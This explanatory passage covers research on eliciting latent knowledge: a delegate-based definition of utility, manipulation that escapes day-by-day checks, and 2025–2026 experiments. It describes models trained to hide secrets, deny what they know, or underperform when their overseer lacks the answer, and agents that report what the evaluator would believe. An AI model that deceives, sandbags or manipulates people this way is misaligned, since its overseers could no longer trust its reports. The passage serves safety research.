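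The critics also offered a more general argument. Suppose a method could take any set of correctly labelled cases and produce a reporter that never says "yes" wrongly and correctly says "yes" in at least one new case. People could add the new case to the set and repeat the process until the reporter could answer every question, including those whose answers depend on values that nobody had put into the original set. The critics found this suspicious, though they didn't derive a contradiction. One reply was that their argument starts with clear questions and ends with unclear ones, which narrow elicitation excludes. Another was that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the agent could choose futures in which the answer is clear. This seems enough for safety if the reporter can recognise ambiguous cases, but that might be hard, as with the dog that looks healthy and starves.

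### A utility function built from delegates

Nobody could use narrow answers to ask directly how good the distant future would be, so they may seem too limited to define a goal for a powerful AI. In an appendix to the 2021 report, Christiano and his co-authors sketched a definition of utility that avoids this question. Its deliberators are mostly future versions of living people, and each has to judge only what happens in the near future.

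Suppose the agent works for Marta, who chairs the village council.

1. The agent considers many possible futures, and most of them contain a version of Marta a day from now. She asks about each version. Has she eaten? Is she well? Has anyone hurt her? Marta then picks the person she would most trust to decide what happens next. This will usually be a version of herself, but she may pick somebody else if she is about to die or thinks the other person is wiser.
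2. That person picks the next delegate from the same set of futures, also by asking the agent questions. Since the person doesn't exist yet, the agent predicts the choice.
3. The agent repeats this for a very long series of delegates, who gradually learn more and come to have opinions about the distant future.
4. The agent predicts how much the last delegate would like each action that is available today, and takes the one with the best prediction.

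If H₀ is Marta and each Hₙ picks Hₙ₊₁, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[V(a)],

where V(a) is how much the last delegate likes a.

The series matters because some harm takes time to appear. Arsenic in drinking water can take years to make people ill, so a day after the well opens, Marta looks equally healthy whether she drank from it or from a bottle. Today's Marta has no reason to prefer either outcome. A delegate from ten years later will know about the illness and can object to the well, even if today's Marta has never heard of arsenic.

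This version assumes a world without chance. In the real world, each person would pick a probability distribution over delegates, and the designers would need a rule for combining the judgments of all the delegates in that distribution. Christiano and colleagues thought they could solve this problem. They were less sure that an AI could answer the necessary conditional questions, such as what Marta would say next week if the agent did one thing today and another tomorrow. They thought this was plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities, at least implicitly.

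The proposal also depends on the delegates having good judgment, because small errors could compound over many steps. If each daily choice had a 0.999 chance of preserving what matters, the chance of preserving it for 1,000 days would be about 0.37. Christiano and colleagues answered that people already run this risk, because what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair, although people in ordinary life don't have a powerful AI choosing among possible versions of them.

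The agent only has to predict that future people will want to be alive, free and in control of some resources, and then keep its options open until they have decided how to use those resources. It doesn't have to predict the last delegate's opinions in detail. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to make similar predictions about its own future copies. The definition therefore assumes that keeping people safe doesn't much hinder an AI competing for influence, and that people will accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to decide.

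### Manipulation that nobody notices

A day-by-day judgment could miss subtle manipulation. In one example from the 2021 report, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote his life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong at any step, and narrow questions wouldn't reveal the cause.

The proposed defence is to compare the person with other versions of himself. Before watching anything, he has no strong preference among the thousands of advertisements he might see. If nearly all the versions who saw other advertisements think filling the world with paperclips would be bad, the agent should give little weight to the one who disagrees, even if nobody understands how his advertisement persuaded him.

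Averaging over possible conditions can fail when the conditions people are adapted to are rare among them. People can breathe only certain mixtures of gases, and other mixtures might slowly drive them mad without any obvious early signs. If the agent considered every possible atmosphere, most versions of a person would go mad, and their opinions would carry the most weight in the average. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the agent favour conditions like those to which people are adapted. This seems sensible for air, but it is harder to say what reading or company people are adapted to.

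The agent might find it easier to make future people contented than to serve them well. To remove this incentive, the definition would have people judge a possible future from outside it, using the agent's answers about what happens there. Making the people in that future easier to please wouldn't improve its score.

### The exchange between Dai and Christiano

In an online discussion of the 2021 report, Dai asked why Christiano had replaced his 2012 definition. One reason was that an AI might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition, a worry Dai had raised at the time. Another, which Christiano considered less important, was that people in an imaginary room with an unlimited computer are very unlike real people and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

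The new definition uses questions that should be easier for the AI, requiring only simple predictions about people and the predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would have to make. The people live in the real world under the AI's protection, though they can still hand decisions to a simulation. Christiano hoped that these people would be indistinguishable from people who actually come to exist, so that none of them would realise they were there only to define a utility function. He also wanted to rely only on answers that a realistic solution to ELK could provide, which didn't seem to include the result of a huge mathematical computation such as centuries of simulated thought.

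Dai wasn't sure that the new questions would be easy. Each person picks a favourite from many possible futures, and it may be improbable. If every choice led to a future with a probability of 0.1 given the one before, the tenth delegate would live in a world with a probability of one in ten billion. An AI can gain power by predicting probable futures, so it might never learn to predict people in such an improbable one. Christiano replied that he had in mind delegates very similar to the people who would exist in the world the AI brought about. He was wary of very alien delegates because they would be hard to predict and might behave strangely. The AI would also reason about the delegates only in abstract terms, without trying to predict their exact words. Delegates like the ones he describes would avoid the problem, but the selection rule doesn't by itself ensure that people will pick them.

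Dai also asked how the last delegate could judge today's choice, since that person would be busy with a life of their own. The AI could put a copy of the delegate in a virtual room, explain Marta's situation and ask what she should do. But the copy would know it wasn't in the real world, which Christiano wanted to avoid.

Christiano answered that, ideally, each person would say what they wanted in their own future, much as they would instruct their AI, and nobody would have to judge a distant choice. Suppose a later delegate in the village asks for a hospital. In one future the agent has saved enough to build it, and in another it hasn't. The agent can compare the two futures and take the action today that leads to the first. The delegates never think about today's action, and they don't know that the agent will use their request to choose among futures.

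Christiano conceded that this probably couldn't work in its strong form. A delegate may become wiser and recognise a past mistake. If pointing it out would lead the agent to choose a different past, that delegate would never exist, so a selfish one might keep quiet. People might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The agent would then have less reason to prepare for their needs, because they would favour their own future even if the agent hadn't prepared for them. The designers could restore that incentive by having people judge only how well the agent had served them, but this would also restore the incentive to manipulate them. He thought many other ways of defining values had the same problem, but worse.

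### Research on ELK in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works even in the worst case, and about a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Much of the later research has been experimental.

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models that contain information they don't reveal. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes some of these models. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared, and found that simple classifiers could often recover the correct answer from the models' middle layers. In 2025 other researchers trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues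 (2026) trained models to underperform when they predict that their overseer doesn't know the answer. These models resist elicitation much better than earlier test models.

Models that nobody has trained to keep secrets may be easier to question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from a large number of its responses, then compared this with asking the model for a single probability. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. Weak models did significantly worse. This measures how well a stated probability predicts the model's other responses, so a model that consistently spoke and acted on what a person would believe could also do well.

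Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get good answers from a model despite flawed feedback. During training, they attached a description of the evaluator's weaknesses to each example. Afterwards, they told the model that its evaluator had no such weaknesses. They hoped the model would have learned how rewards vary with the evaluator's quality, and would then give the answers an ideal evaluator would reward.

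In one experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, so accepting earned more when s was above 1. The value of s varied from 0.5 to 1.5 and was given in a label. When then tested with a label that set s to 0, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. That average combines six training runs in which the method worked and three in which it failed.

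In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on responses to political questions, each written from one of four political viewpoints and labelled accordingly. When they asked for unbiased responses, an AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, against 49.8% without labels. The model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half the drop. These are small experiments on ideas the model already shares with people. A model can easily understand what it means to evaluate a sum perfectly. But if its plans depended on physics no person had thought of, it might have to translate between its concepts and ours before it could work out what an ideal human evaluator would say.

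Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, representing the world as a network of causes and effects, with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In their example, an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind has to answer whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't base the reward directly on whether the answer is true.

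They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will report what the evaluator would believe. This extends the human simulator to evaluators who aren't human. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation, a training method that doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

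The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an agent could still be honest. It also doesn't cover methods that examine how an agent reaches its answers and favour honest reasoning, which Christiano and his co-authors had been trying to design. For both results, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so neither result addresses ontology mismatch. Without that assumption, they wrote, it may be hard even to define ELK, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be when the question is about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.
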